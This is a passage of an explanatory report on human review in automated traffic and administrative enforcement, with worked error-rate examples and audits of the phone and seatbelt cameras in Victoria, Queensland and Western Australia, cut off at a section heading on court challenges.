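# Human review of automated enforcement: partially and fully automated inspection in public administration

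## How inspection work is divided between software and officials

Automated enforcement is the use of software by public bodies to find breaches of the law and, in some systems, to penalise them. Traffic authorities use it on roadside photographs, tax offices use it on aerial images, and labour and welfare agencies use it to find people whose entries differ between two sets of government data. Inspection used to begin with an official visiting a site. Software now does much of the detection, and the work left to officials varies widely between systems. Some authorities have a person confirm every suspected breach before a letter goes out, while others send the letter automatically and have a person read the file only if the recipient complains. Roehl, who studies automated decisions in public administration, describes both kinds of system as increasing, with officials and computer systems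 sharing the authority to decide.

### From selection to objection

Inspection begins with selection, the choice of whom to inspect. A roadside camera photographs every vehicle that passes, so a traffic authority selects by choosing sites and hours, while a labour inspectorate draws up a list of employers. The list matters because inspectors are scarce. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, found that Germany, Ireland, Norway, Poland and Portugal all had too few inspectors to cover every workplace, and it considers data-driven targeting essential for that reason.

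The next step is detection. Software examines the photograph and calculates a score for how likely it is that the driver is holding a phone. If the score passes a set threshold, the software flags the case, which establishes only a suspicion of a breach. An official may then check whether the dark object in the photograph really is a phone, which is called validation. The decision is a separate step because the law usually requires considering more than the photograph. An exemption may apply, for example, or a warning may be enough. An authority can put validation and decision on one screen with one button, which makes it easy to forget that they are different questions. After the decision comes notification, when the authority sends the vehicle's registered owner a notice with a penalty and a deadline. If the owner makes an objection, somebody reopens the file.

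An authority can automate any of these stages without automating the others. A food safety agency might use software to rank restaurants by risk and have an inspector do the rest. A parking warden might spot an offence in person and have a computer produce the notice. In Spain, according to the European Labour Authority's *Executive Summary Study visit Automated procedure on formal infringements* (2024), the labour inspectorate's software detected certain breaches and generated the sanctions, but inspectors reviewed each sanction before the employer received it.

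Inspection can be automated to different degrees, but it is useful to separate partial from full automation by what happens before a notice is issued. Inspection is partially automated when software flags cases and an official must confirm each one before the authority issues any notice or penalty. It is fully automated when software detects the breach and issues the notice without an official looking at the case first. People may still choose the sites, set the threshold and answer objections in a fully automated system.

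### Three jobs for a person

One scale of automation, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, ranks machines by how much they do on their own. At the fifth level, the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At the sixth, it carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. The scale treats this as one more increase in machine authority, but Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the person's role changes in kind. In their view, nothing happens at the fifth level without the person, whereas at the sixth the person can stop or redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself.

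Suppose one authority sends each notice only after an official approves it, and another sends all its notices at midnight unless an official stops them. The official's screen might look the same in both offices, but if she is ill and nobody covers for her, the first authority sends no notices and the second sends all of them.

In the arrangement called the gate, an official decides every case the software flags. This gives her the most control but takes the most time, because her workload grows with the number of flags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes how review degrades into rubber-stamping as volume rises, with officials approving the machine's output as a formality.

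Having officials step in only on exceptions takes far fewer hours. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two forms of this: in a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, while in error detection the person has to notice the mistake. Handover works only as well as the mechanism that triggers it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a system may register high uncertainty and continue anyway if nobody built in a way to pass the case to a person. Handover can also miss mistakes the system makes with confidence. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers designs that send uncertain predictions to people, and notes that people may then merely rubber-stamp the certain ones.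 A black wallet that scores 99% as a phone would never reach the official as a doubtful case. Error detection could catch the wallet, but it requires sustained attention to a process that mostly runs without incident, and Darapaneni and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such vigilance decays.

The third job is hearing objections. Here review on objection replaces validation, so the official sees only contested cases. Unlike a colleague who validates flags, she can learn facts from the recipient that no photograph or database contains. But the recipient has to open the letter, understand it and think an objection worth making. The review also happens only after the recipient has received the notice, and Baum and Laux attach great importance to whether a person can intervene before an output takes effect. An authority can reduce this problem by suspending the penalty until the objection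 period ends.

### Why an approval click may not be oversight

Baum and Laux argue that requiring a human act before each notice is sent does not make the gate the safest of these arrangements. They define an overseer as someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor the process, who is in a position to intervene, and who can thereby substantially reduce the risks. An official who must click "approve" on every case but judges none of them does not meet this definition, even though no notice can be sent without her. A colleague with the time and authority to halt a faulty system might protect the public better while handling very few files.

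The EDPS reaches a similar conclusion by looking at how officials behave. If an official accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept machine output without enough checking. The EDPS calls the result "quasi-automation", a term from a 2019 work by Wagner. Its example is HART, a tool that Durham Constabulary in England introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. This suggests automation bias but does not prove it, since officers who weighed every case carefully would also follow a good tool most of the time.

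Working conditions are a better guide than formal authority to whether an official's click involves judgement. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a decision-support tool for caseworkers who handle benefits. Avola's entry in an algorithm register, a public list of the software that government bodies use, stresses that the caseworker has the final say. A participant in the study pointed out that the entry does not mention that caseworkers may be short of time, or that those who depart from Avola's recommendation must write a justification, which quality assurance staff then check. Disagreeing with Avola therefore takes more work than agreeing. *Unequal Uncertainty* suggests that the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping is probably to require reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, which would remove this imbalance.

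Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that the phrase "human in the loop" implies safety without anyone examining what the human does, much as "greenwashing" makes a product's environmental record look better than it is. The human's role also matters in law. Under *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, a decision counts as solely automated when it has no meaningful human involvement.

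### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the quality of review. One million vehicles pass a set of cameras, and 5,000 of the drivers (0.5%) are committing an offence. The software catches 90% of them, so it flags 4,500 and misses 500. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 995,000 drivers, or 9,950 people.

A false positive is a flag or notice against someone who committed no breach, and a false negative is a breach that the software or the reviewer lets pass. Precision is the share of flags or notices that are correct. Here, 4,500 of the 14,450 flags are correct, so precision is 31%. The software classified about 99% of all vehicles correctly, but more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong. This is because innocent drivers outnumber offenders by 199 to one, so a small error rate among them produces more wrong flags than a high detection rate among offenders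 produces correct ones.

If a reviewer rejects 95% of the false flags and mistakenly rejects 5% of the true ones, about 498 false flags and 4,275 true ones remain, so roughly 10% of the fines are wrong. If a second, equally accurate reviewer checks everything the first approved, and the two err independently, about 25 of the remaining 4,086 fines are wrong, or 0.6%.

| Arrangement | Fines issued | Wrong fines | Share wrong | Offenders not fined |
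|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review before the notice | 14,450 | 9,950 | 69% | 500 |
| One reviewer | 4,773 | 498 | 10% | 725 |
| Two reviewers, independent errors | 4,086 | 25 | 0.6% | 939 |
| Two reviewers, second passes half of the first's wrong approvals | 4,310 | 249 | 6% | 939 |

The last row shows the result when the two reviews are partly independent. Multiplying the two reviewers' miss rates (5% of 5%) is valid only if a case that fools the first is no more likely than any other to fool the second. Darapaneni and colleagues make the same point about layers of defence in AI security, also with illustrative numbers. They say that filters fail together when they are built from the same family of models or share a language they cannot read. Two officials can fail together because they look at the same blurred photograph after the same training, and the second may be able to see that the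 first has already approved the fine. If the second reviewer lets through every mistake the first made, the extra check removes no wrong fines.

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) therefore calls for more than one person to oversee high-impact decisions independently, and for a record of how often they agree. In the example, an independent second reviewer would reject about one in seven of the cases that the first approved, so one who rejects almost none is just signing off on the first reviewer's decisions. The first reviewer's approval rate should also be judged against the software's precision. At 31% precision, she should approve about a third of the flags, so a rate of 95% would mean that she had stopped checking them. With near-perfect software, the same rate would be normal.

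If the single reviewer grows tired and rejects 80% of the false flags instead of 95%, the share of fines that are wrong rises from 10% to about 32%. The share also rises if the authority lowers the software's threshold for flagging a case. If the software then catches 95% of offenders but wrongly flags 3% of everyone else, the reviewer faces 34,600 flags. Even if she again rejects 95% of the false ones, the authority fines about 240 more offenders and about 1,000 more innocent people than it did at the original threshold, and a quarter of all its fines are wrong.

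Review on objection would start from the first row of the table. If three in ten wrongly fined drivers object and all of them succeed, 6,965 wrong fines still stand.

The EDPS holds that a system which needs frequent human correction to work properly is deficient and should stay out of production until its operator has mitigated the risks. That seems right for a system that issues fines by itself. It applies less well to software that only narrows a million photographs to 14,450 for a person to examine, because rejecting most of the 14,450 is then the reviewer's ordinary work. If the reviewer stops doing that work, the EDPS's objection applies in full.

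### The arguments for each arrangement

The first argument for full automation is the volume and cost of human review. At thirty seconds a flag, the single reviewer in the example needs about 120 hours for every million vehicles, so a network that photographs a hundred million vehicles a year would need 12,000 hours of review. Software also applies the same threshold to every image at any hour, whereas officials' judgments vary from person to person and change late in a shift. Some breaches also require little judgment. For example, the European Labour Authority notes that when a Spanish employer registers a worker late, the social security files record the delay automatically.

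Defenders of validation can reply that partial automation has already saved nearly all the labour, since looking at all million photographs would take over 8,000 hours, and that full automation saves only the remainder. They can also point out that consistent software repeats a fault for every driver whose photograph has the feature that triggers it. Records can be wrong too. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* describes a hypothetical case in which out-of-date data lead to a wrongful denial of benefits because the caseworker fails to catch the error. An official who looks at a case can notice context missing from the data, but may also miss errors, as the caseworker does in this scenario.

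It is less clear whether partial or full automation is better for accountability. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) summarises work by Calo and Citron, who list ways automation can weaken public administration: sanctions that nobody can explain, outputs without reasons, and records with too little detail for a court to review. An official who has judged a case can give reasons for the decision. But Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. Full automation at least makes it clear that the authority, not an individual clerk, produced the notice. However, it also leaves the people who are fined to find mistakes that the authority's staff would otherwise look for.

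## Phone and seatbelt cameras in Victoria and Queensland: every flag checked by people

The Australian states of Victoria and Queensland use roadside cameras to catch drivers holding phones and people travelling without a seatbelt. Both systems are partially automated, and a public body makes the final decision on each fine. Auditors examined Queensland's system in 2025 and Victoria's in 2026, and their figures show what happens to cases between the photograph and the fine.

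### How the cameras work

A police officer at the roadside can easily miss a driver who is texting. In notes explaining its camera regulation, the Queensland Government (2021) cited research showing that drivers commonly hold a phone down near the lap to escape police attention. A camera angled down through the windscreen can photograph the lap.

Victoria puts its cameras on unmarked trailers, which a contractor moves between approved sites. According to the Victorian Government's *Distracted driver and seatbelt detection cameras*, each trailer carries two cameras and an infrared flash, so it can work day or night and in any weather. The evidence for a fine is three images: the number plate, the cabin from the front, and the cabin from above. Software checks the images against built-in rules for apparent offences. It deletes the images if it finds no apparent offence and otherwise flags the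 vehicle for people to check.

Victorian drivers may not hold a phone or rest one on the body, but a phone in a mount does not count as a portable device, and neither does a two-way radio. This makes the checkers' task difficult, because a hand around a radio microphone looks much like a hand around a phone. A mistake also has serious consequences for the driver. A statement from the Premier of Victoria put the penalty for using a phone at A$611 and four demerit points, which count towards licence suspension.

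Queensland has used similar cameras, developed by the company Acusensus, since July 2021, as iTnews reported in *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. Under the Queensland Government's regulation, each image has a label naming the offence "possibly detected by the system".

### Victoria's review chain

Victoria's cameras began operating on 31 March 2023. According to the Road Safety Camera Commissioner (2024), an independent official who then oversaw the camera system, the state sent 11,038 advisory letters instead of fines in the first three months. Fines began on 1 July. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, 2026) reports that most of the people who check flags work for Jenoptik Australia, the contractor that places the trailers and runs the software. Jenoptik has subcontracted part of the checking.

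Suppose a driver holding a black wallet passes a camera trailer, and the software flags her. The auditors include a photograph of a wallet as an example of an object people could mistake for a phone. A Jenoptik employee checks the image first and can reject it immediately. If he thinks it may show a phone, the case goes to the next stage.

A team leader then confirms that the camera session was valid, for instance that the trailer stood where it should have. If roadworks or bad weather rule out a planned site, Jenoptik may switch at short notice to another on the agreed list and get police approval afterwards. If a session was invalid, Jenoptik rejects its images, including any of people who really were on the phone.

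If the session was valid, two employees examine the image independently. If they disagree on the outcome, a team leader decides. An image goes to Victoria Police as a doubtful case if the team leader cannot tell what it shows, or if both employees are unsure. Company staff may also reject such "low-confidence" images themselves, which ends the case before it reaches the police.

Victoria Police makes the final decision and issues the fine. The team that does this also handles the state's other camera offences, and its members can ask a supervisor about a difficult image. A driver who disputes the fine can go to court, where the police bear the cost and risk of the case. The Auditor-General's Office regards this as an incentive for the police to make the initial decision accurately.

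The two employees may still make the same errors, since they judge the same photograph by the same company procedures. Jenoptik also revises those procedures based on police decisions about low-confidence images. This should bring the company's judgments closer to those of the police, which is an improvement as long as the police are right. If the police habitually accepted one kind of misleading image, Jenoptik's staff would learn to accept it too. The auditors do not report how often the two employees disagreed, although the European Data Protection Supervisor wants authorities to record that kind of figure.

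### What happened to 31 million vehicles

Between July 2023 and September 2025, the cameras photographed 31,437,979 vehicles and Victoria Police issued 188,493 fines. About 45% were for using a phone or other device and 55% were for seatbelt offences. Out of every 1,000 vehicles, the software flagged 147, Jenoptik's reviewers passed seven to the police, and the police fined six.

About 96% of flagged vehicles, or 141 of every 147, led to no fine. Across the whole period, people must have looked at roughly 4.6 million flagged vehicles and rejected more than 4.4 million of them. At thirty seconds a vehicle, the first look alone would have taken about 38,000 hours. Looking at every vehicle without the software would have taken about 260,000 hours.

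The 96% covers only flagged vehicles, so it is not the software's error rate. It leaves out the 853 of every 1,000 vehicles that the software cleared, most of them presumably correctly. Even if all 141 rejected flags were false positives, the software would have wrongly flagged about 14% of the innocent vehicles. That is still a high rate, and a low threshold for flagging may partly explain it. When people check every flag, a false positive takes some of their time, but an offender whom the software clears will not be caught. An authority can therefore reasonably choose a low threshold and have its reviewers reject most of the flags.

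Some of the 141 were probably offenders too, because Jenoptik rejects all images from invalid sessions and its staff can reject images too unclear to serve as evidence. The Auditor-General's Office does not break the rejections down by reason, so nobody can calculate the software's exact precision from its figures. But unless offending is many times more common than the fines suggest, most of the rejected flags showed people who had done nothing wrong.

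If Victoria had automatically fined everyone the software flagged, it would have sent out about 23 fines that its reviewers rejected for each one that the police approved. An authority that removed the reviewers, as a proposal in New South Wales envisages, would presumably raise the software's threshold first, which would lead to fewer such fines but miss more offenders. The 96% rejection rate therefore reflects how the software was set up to work with reviewers, and is little guide to how it would perform alone.

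A low threshold also intrudes on more people's privacy. Human reviewers saw pictures of the people inside about one vehicle in seven, and nearly all of those vehicles led to no fine.

The police, who review cases last, rejected about one in seven of those they received, which is some evidence against rubber-stamping. That share is based on rounded figures, and the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 20%. Jenoptik also sends the police images that its own staff could not decide on. If most of the rejections came from those images, the police could still have approved the clear-looking cases with little thought.

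### Queensland's figures

Queensland has fewer stages of review than Victoria. An employee of the vendor checks each photograph that the software flags and refers possible offences to the Queensland Revenue Office, the state agency that issues the fines. Two people there review each possible offence. The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the volumes for 2024, which can be compared with Victoria's.

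| | Victoria, July 2023 to September 2025 | Queensland, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What the total counts | Vehicles photographed | Assessments by the software |
| Total | 31,437,979 | 208.4 million |
| Flags reviewed by people | About 4.6 million (147 per 1,000) | 2.7 million (13 per 1,000) |
| Cases passed to the public body that decides | About 220,000 | 137,000 |
| Fines | 188,493 | 114,000, including fines later withdrawn |
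| Share of flags that led to no fine | 96% | 96% |

The totals in the table count different things. Queensland's software can assess the same photograph once for a phone offence and again for a seatbelt offence, so the 208.4 million assessments came from fewer vehicles. If the software assessed every vehicle exactly twice, the cameras recorded about 104 million vehicles and the state issued about 1.1 fines per 1,000 vehicles, compared with six in Victoria.

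The gap may be this large because Victoria's trailers are placed where more people offend, or because Queensland's reviewers demand clearer evidence. Queensland's software also flags a much smaller share of what it checks. It could be better at distinguishing phones from other objects, or it could use a higher threshold and miss more offenders. Counts of flags and fines would look the same in either case. They don't show how many offences the software missed, although the Queensland Audit Office presents them as providing insight into the program's accuracy.

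The 96% figures show that both states depend heavily on reviewers to reject flags. The match is weak evidence that the systems are alike, since two systems can reach the same ratio with very different software, thresholds and standards of evidence. Queensland's auditors consider the volume of review useful because it lets the vendor's staff check more of the software's assessments while its accuracy improves.

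The Revenue Office's two reviewers rejected about 17% of the cases that reached them. As in Victoria, that rate is too high for the review to be a pure formality. The 114,000 fines include some that the state later withdrew, but the audit does not give the number. As Western Australia found, a fine can be withdrawn even after two people have approved it.

### Company employees do most of the rejecting

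Although a public body takes the final decision in both states, the vendors' employees appear to catch most of the software's mistakes. Of every 141 flagged vehicles in Victoria that led to no fine, Jenoptik's reviewers rejected 140 and the police rejected one. In Queensland, the vendor's staff also made about 99% of the rejections. If Jenoptik's reviewers began passing cases on without checking them properly, Victoria Police could receive up to twenty times as many images as it does now, and nearly all of them would be ones that Jenoptik currently rejects.

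The Victorian Government calls the people who check the flags "qualified independent officers". They are independent of the police, but some work for Jenoptik, the company whose software they check. In *New road safety cameras launched in Victoria* (2023), the Road Safety Camera Commissioner promised to monitor whether the human verifiers were well trained, qualified and independent. The commissioner's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025) described the post as the only one of its kind in the world. The state has since abolished the post, according to Drive's *Victoria's road safety camera commissioner axed as part of massive government cuts*.

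Officials are well placed to catch a vendor's false alarms, but not the offences its reviewers miss. If Jenoptik passes on an image of a wallet, the police can reject it, but they never see an image of a real phone that Jenoptik has rejected. The state's Department of Justice and Community Safety, which runs the program, does some checking of its own by emailing rejected images back to Jenoptik to find out how the company reached its decisions.

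The department also measures Jenoptik against 21 performance indicators, eight of which concern how accurately the cameras, software and reviewers identify offences. It samples Jenoptik's data for some indicators but relies on the company's own unverified figures for others, which the Auditor-General's Office recommended it start verifying. This weakness is most serious if it extends to the accuracy indicators, because Jenoptik would then be operating the software, reviewing its output and assessing its own accuracy.

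### What the auditors approved and what they criticised

The Victorian Auditor-General's Office concluded that the process for verifying images and issuing fines was working as intended and reduced the risk of incorrect fines. It based this on the design of the process, such as the separate checks, consistent police procedures and access to supervisors. These are good reasons to expect few wrong fines, but the report does not give the proportion of the 188,493 fines that were wrong, so it does not establish how accurate the final decisions were.

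It mostly criticised the administration around the review chain. The police could not always show evidence for their choice of camera sites, and the department could not show whether the cameras were reducing deaths and injuries. The department's software records were also incomplete. In March 2024 it approved a change to the software after an outside company had tested it, and Jenoptik tried the new version on two cameras. The department has no record of what happened after May 2024, so it could not be certain which version the cameras were running. In December 2025 it approved another version, which Jenoptik installed on every camera. The figure of 147 flags per 1,000 vehicles predates that upgrade and may combine the output of more than one version.

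Auditors found more working controls in Queensland. The Department of Transport and Main Roads compares the software's results with human assessments every week and meets the vendor every quarter. Automated cropping hides irrelevant details of a photograph from the vendor's reviewers. But the department had never carried out a full ethical risk assessment, which state policy has required since September 2024. The Queensland Audit Office concluded that the department was not effectively managing aspects of the ethical risks. The cameras were older than the policy, and the department had mostly relied on privacy assessments. It promised to complete the ethical risk assessment by 31 December 2025.

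The Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025) suggests a kind of problem that a broader assessment might identify. James Lister, who chaired the committee questioning the auditors, said that several constituents had come to him after receiving seatbelt fines. They had medical reasons for not wearing a belt, and for years they had kept a doctor's letter in the glove box to show any officer who stopped them. The letter no longer seemed to be enough, because the state now expected people to complete a new form. Lister was passing on complaints, and nobody at the hearing said how many such fines there had been. Still, his example shows a problem that adding reviewers would not solve. Even if three people correctly agree that a passenger has no belt on, the fine could still be wrong, because none of them can see the letter.

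### Missed offences and deleted images

If the software wrongly flags a driver, reviewers have several chances to catch the error before a fine is issued. If it wrongly clears an offender, it deletes the images, normally without anyone seeing them. Neither state's auditors published an estimate of how many offences the software misses. The cameras may miss others before the software can check for them, because Jenoptik's contract allows up to 5% of passing cars to go without clear and usable images.

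The images can show the faces of people inside their own cars, the great majority of whom have broken no law, so Victoria's regulations require the department and Jenoptik to delete images that show no offence. They must do so within 24 hours if the software rejected the image, or within 30 days if a person rejected it later. They may keep images for up to six months if they need them for monitoring. In Tasmania, software destroys cleared images and prevents anyone from viewing them, according to the Tasmanian Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt detection*. New Zealand's transport agency, NZTA, kept only four anonymous photographs from a six-month trial in 2022 and deleted the rest within 48 hours, according to its *Mobile phone and seatbelt trial results*.

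To estimate how many offences the software misses, someone has to examine a sample of cleared images before they are deleted. Victoria's department retrieves images from the cameras to check the software's accuracy. The sample has to be large because missed offences are rare. Suppose the software misses a quarter of all offenders, or two for every six whom the police fine. Those two are among 853 cleared vehicles, so a person who examined 10,000 cleared vehicles would find about 23 offenders. By chance, she could easily find as few as 15 or as many as 32, so her estimate of the share missed could be anywhere from 18% to 31%.

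Six months is long enough to do that once. The limit is a bigger problem when the software changes, because the fairest way to compare two versions is to run both on the same photographs. By the time Victoria approved its new version in December 2025, any cleared images from the March 2024 test should have been deleted more than a year earlier. Images that led to fines can't replace them, because they show only offences the software found.

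Victoria's department dealt with this conflict by breaking the regulations. Its written procedure allowed it to keep images indefinitely to improve the software, and it held some images from its accuracy checks for longer than six months. It said it had needed them to answer an information request from the Auditor-General's Office, which was conducting a separate audit of revenue from fines. The Office replied that the department had never mentioned the time limit. The department has since deleted the images. Jenoptik's backup system stored everything for seven years until the audit led the company to change it in February 2026.

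Some accuracy testing can avoid the conflict. An authority can delete the photographs but keep a tally of what its reviewers found in them, which is enough to track the miss rate over time. It can also photograph volunteers holding phones, wallets and radios, and keep the images for as long as the volunteers consent, although staged pictures may be easier to judge than real traffic. Queensland's weekly checks might also give a running estimate of the miss rate, if they include images the software cleared. Tony Guerrero of the Queensland Audit Office told the parliamentary committee that the results are used to train the model. If the checks covered only flagged images, this training could reduce false alarms, but it would include no examples of the offences the software had missed.

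Without an estimate of missed offences, the program's apparent success is also hard to interpret. Victoria's official camera website reports that 0.69% of road users broke the phone and seatbelt rules in July to September 2023, and 0.47% in the same months of 2025. If that rate comes from the cameras' own detections, as its size suggests, it counts every offender the software missed as obeying the rules. The fall could mean that fewer people broke the rules, or that the software missed more of those who did. In surveys, the share of drivers and passengers who reported using a phone was 52% in both 2022 and 2024. Since the department cannot be certain which version of the software was running for much of the period, it cannot rule out that changes in the software caused part of the fall.

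## Western Australia: fines withdrawn after two people had checked them

Western Australia began fining drivers for phone and seatbelt offences caught by its new cameras on 8 October 2025. Its system is partially automated, like those in Victoria and Queensland. According to the WA Government's *Safety cameras*, software deletes any image in which it finds no suspected offence, and at least two "independent human adjudicators" review each remaining image before the state decides whether to issue a fine. The government does not say who employs the adjudicators or what they are independent of.

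In the first six months, the state issued more than 53,000 seatbelt fines and withdrew about 2,050 of them. If the adjudicators followed the stated procedure, at least two people had approved each withdrawn fine. The explanations from the minister and from drivers mostly concern facts that the photographs did not show, so the withdrawals do not necessarily mean the adjudicators were careless.

### What the numbers count

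The motoring site WhichCar reported in April 2026 that the state had issued 53,890 seatbelt fines, worth more than A$29 million, between 8 October and 17 April. The Department of Transport and Major Infrastructure, which handles the fines, received review requests from 3,381 motorists and cancelled 2,043 fines. 4X4 Australia's *Heavy handed AI seatbelt fines overturned in WA amid wave of appeals* also gives 3,381 as the number of motorists who formally challenged their fines, but Bunch's *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* gives it as the number of fines. The two counts would differ slightly because some drivers contested several fines at once.

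Both percentages in the public argument come from these figures. The 2,043 cancelled fines are 60% of the 3,381 that drivers contested and just under 4% of all 53,890. Drivers did not contest 94% of the fines.

The April count covers only seatbelt fines, which were less than a third of the fines at the start. WhichCar's *Incredible $13million in fines issued after first month of AI road-safety cameras* lists 12,288 fines for phones, 10,285 for seatbelts and 9,282 for speeding. A count of withdrawn phone fines would be a better test of how well the adjudicators read images, because a wallet in the hand can look like a phone.

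Little is also known about how many flags the adjudicators reject. In the eight months before fines began, the cameras detected more than 380,000 potential breaches and the state sent 65,000 caution notices. If rejections by adjudicators explain the whole difference, they rejected about five in six flags, a lower share than the 96% in Victoria and Queensland. But the state may not have sent a caution for every breach it confirmed, so the comparison is rough.

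### Why neither 4% nor 60% is the error rate

Drivers with good grounds for contesting a fine are probably more likely to do so. A driver who knows she had no belt on will probably pay, while one whose passenger has a medical condition has a reason to write to the department. The contested fines should therefore include an unusually large share of weak ones, so 60% is almost certainly too high an estimate for all fines.

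The 4% figure has the opposite problem, because it counts every uncontested fine as correct. Some people who paid may have had a good case but decided contesting the fine was not worth the trouble. Elli Figomnari, a disability support worker, had three of four fines withdrawn, but according to Lam Giang (2026), in *Hàng nghìn tài xế bị camera AI phạt oan*, she waited more than two months for a process that should have taken six weeks. Other drivers may have paid because they assumed they were always liable for a passenger's seat belt.

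About 50,500 fines went uncontested, so even a low error rate among them would considerably raise the share of all fines that a review would overturn. If a review would have overturned 1% of the uncontested fines, that share would be 4.7%. At 5% it would be 8.5%, and at 10% it would be 13%.

The true error rate could be well above 4%, but it could also be lower, because the department withdrew some fines out of leniency, and drivers who receive leniency may well have committed the offence. If half of the 2,043 withdrawals were made out of leniency, the department would have found errors in only about 2% of the fines it issued.

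By September the state had issued more than 81,000 seatbelt fines and overturned about 5,700, or 7%, WhichCar reported. About 27,000 of the fines and 3,650 of the withdrawals had come since April. The percentage was bound to rise in any case, because drivers fined in early April had hardly had time to contest their fines by 17 April. Many of the later withdrawals probably concerned older fines, and publicity about successful appeals may have encouraged more people to contest.

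A better estimate would require rechecking fines that drivers paid without contesting, and none of the published percentages comes from such a check. If the department chose 1,000 of these fines at random, gave the photographs to new staff and found that 50 were wrong, the true share would probably be between about 4% and 6.5%. This check would find only misread photographs. To find medical exemptions or passengers who had briefly moved a belt, the department would also have to ask the drivers. The road safety minister, Reece Whitby, promised that the Road Safety Commissioner would review infringements across the state, but the review would show how many fines were wrong only if it included individual fines that nobody had contested.

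### What the adjudicators could see

The department has not published a breakdown of the withdrawals by cause. Statements by officials and reports of individual cases indicate the likely causes, but not how common each one was.

| Possible cause | Evidence from Western Australia | Could an adjudicator see it in the photograph? |
|---|---|---|
| Misread image | No count, and no confirmed case in the press reports | Yes, if the image is clear enough |
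| Medical exemption | The opposition mentions passengers with disabilities, without a count | No, the evidence is a document |
| A passenger or child moved the belt | Several reported cases | Only the belt's position, not how long it was there or whether the driver knew |
| Several fines before the first notice arrived | The minister and officials confirm that it happened | No, but the state's own records would show the other fines |
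| Leniency | The minister confirms it for fines in quick succession | No, it is a decision about a breach that may be real |

The causes overlap. For example, a driver might incur three fines for the same child's seatbelt before the first letter arrives, and the department might then waive two of them.

A second adjudicator can catch misread images more easily than other errors, unless both adjudicators make the same mistake. Avinash Singh of the law firm Astor Legal told WhichCar that AI cameras had mistaken wallets, glasses cases and battery packs for phones. He was speaking about the technology in general, though, and his examples are not evidence about the Western Australian withdrawals, which concern seatbelts.

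Reports about passengers are much more common. disassociated's *AI powered traffic cameras enforce road laws with an iron fist* (2026) quotes an ABC article about Lisa Taylor, whose 11-year-old daughter slipped one arm out of her seatbelt more than two hours into a drive home from a holiday. A camera photographed the car at that point. The photograph could show that the belt was in the wrong place, but not how long it had been there.

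WhichCar reported that a large proportion of the fines concerned passengers, especially children, but gave no number. In an answer to its parliament, Queensland reported that 33,288 of its 56,342 seatbelt fines from cameras between November 2021 and November 2022, or 59%, were for the front-seat passenger. If the share in Western Australia is similar, most of its seatbelt fines go to drivers for something a passenger did.

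Repeat fines have a different cause. A police officer who stops a car tells the driver about the problem immediately, but a camera's notice arrives later, and the driver may pass more cameras in the meantime. Steven Shaw, from Perth, received four fines over two months because his passenger was wearing her seatbelt improperly. The fines came to more than A$2,000 and 20 demerit points, according to NetFM's *Millions of dollars in AI camera fines wiped*. The department withdrew all but the first.

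That outcome fits a policy of holding a driver responsible for the first offence and forgiving later ones committed before the driver could have known about the first. Each of Shaw's four photographs might have shown a real breach. Two adjudicators who judged them one at a time would have had no reason to reject any of them. To notice the pattern, they would have needed to look up the car's other recent fines. The department holds those records, so it can check them without waiting for an objection. It could, for example, hold back a second notice whenever the offence took place before the first notice reached the driver.

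The 60% success rate is therefore weak evidence about how well the adjudicators did their work. They decided whether a photograph showed an offence, while the officials who handled the reviews heard from the driver and then decided whether the fine should stand. Both groups could have done their work well and still reached different answers about the same fine.

### The minister's defence and the critics' case

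Whitby saw the withdrawals as a sign that the system was working. He said in an interview reported in *'Outrageous Mess'* (Ho, 2026) that the state had waived fines for people fined in quick succession "because they simply weren't aware of the technology catching them out". He promised that anyone with a legitimate complaint would get "a fair crack", and took the low share of overturned fines to mean that most people accepted they had done the wrong thing.

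Paying a fine is weaker evidence of guilt than Whitby suggested, since contesting one takes time. But A$550 and four demerit points give drivers a much stronger reason to object than a small parking fine would, so it is unlikely that tens of thousands of drivers with an obvious defence chose to pay. Whitby's argument is better evidence that most of the fines were justified than it is for any particular percentage.

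Whitby also argued that the cameras had changed how people behave and had saved lives. The drop in seatbelt fines, from about 280 a day up to mid-April 2026 to fewer than 200 a day between then and September, is consistent with a change in behaviour. But the state could also have moved the trailers to quieter roads, or the adjudicators could have become stricter about what they approved. Checking whether the cameras saved lives would require crash figures, which Whitby did not give in that interview.

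Ross Taylor, who campaigns against the way the state uses the cameras, called the system an "outrageous mess". He thought the penalty should differ when a passenger rather than the driver wears a belt incorrectly, and that the state should have sent warnings for minor offences or ignored them. He believed it had not done so because it would have lost revenue. The government replies that all the money from the fines goes into a road safety fund. That addresses the suggestion that the state can spend the money on anything, but not the complaint about fairness.

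Basil Zempilas, the leader of the opposition, argued that the government should have solved these problems during the eight-month warning period. This criticism is reasonable, at least for the repeat fines, because the period was long enough to show how often the same car appeared again before its owner had received a letter. The state could have written a rule for such cases before the first fine. Instead, drivers had to ask for a review. In the meantime, Shaw spent two or three weeks not knowing whether he had lost his licence, and Albany Advertiser's *Drivers lose licences after AI road safety cameras detect passengers* reports that some drivers lost theirs because of passengers' belts.

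### Fines contested in court

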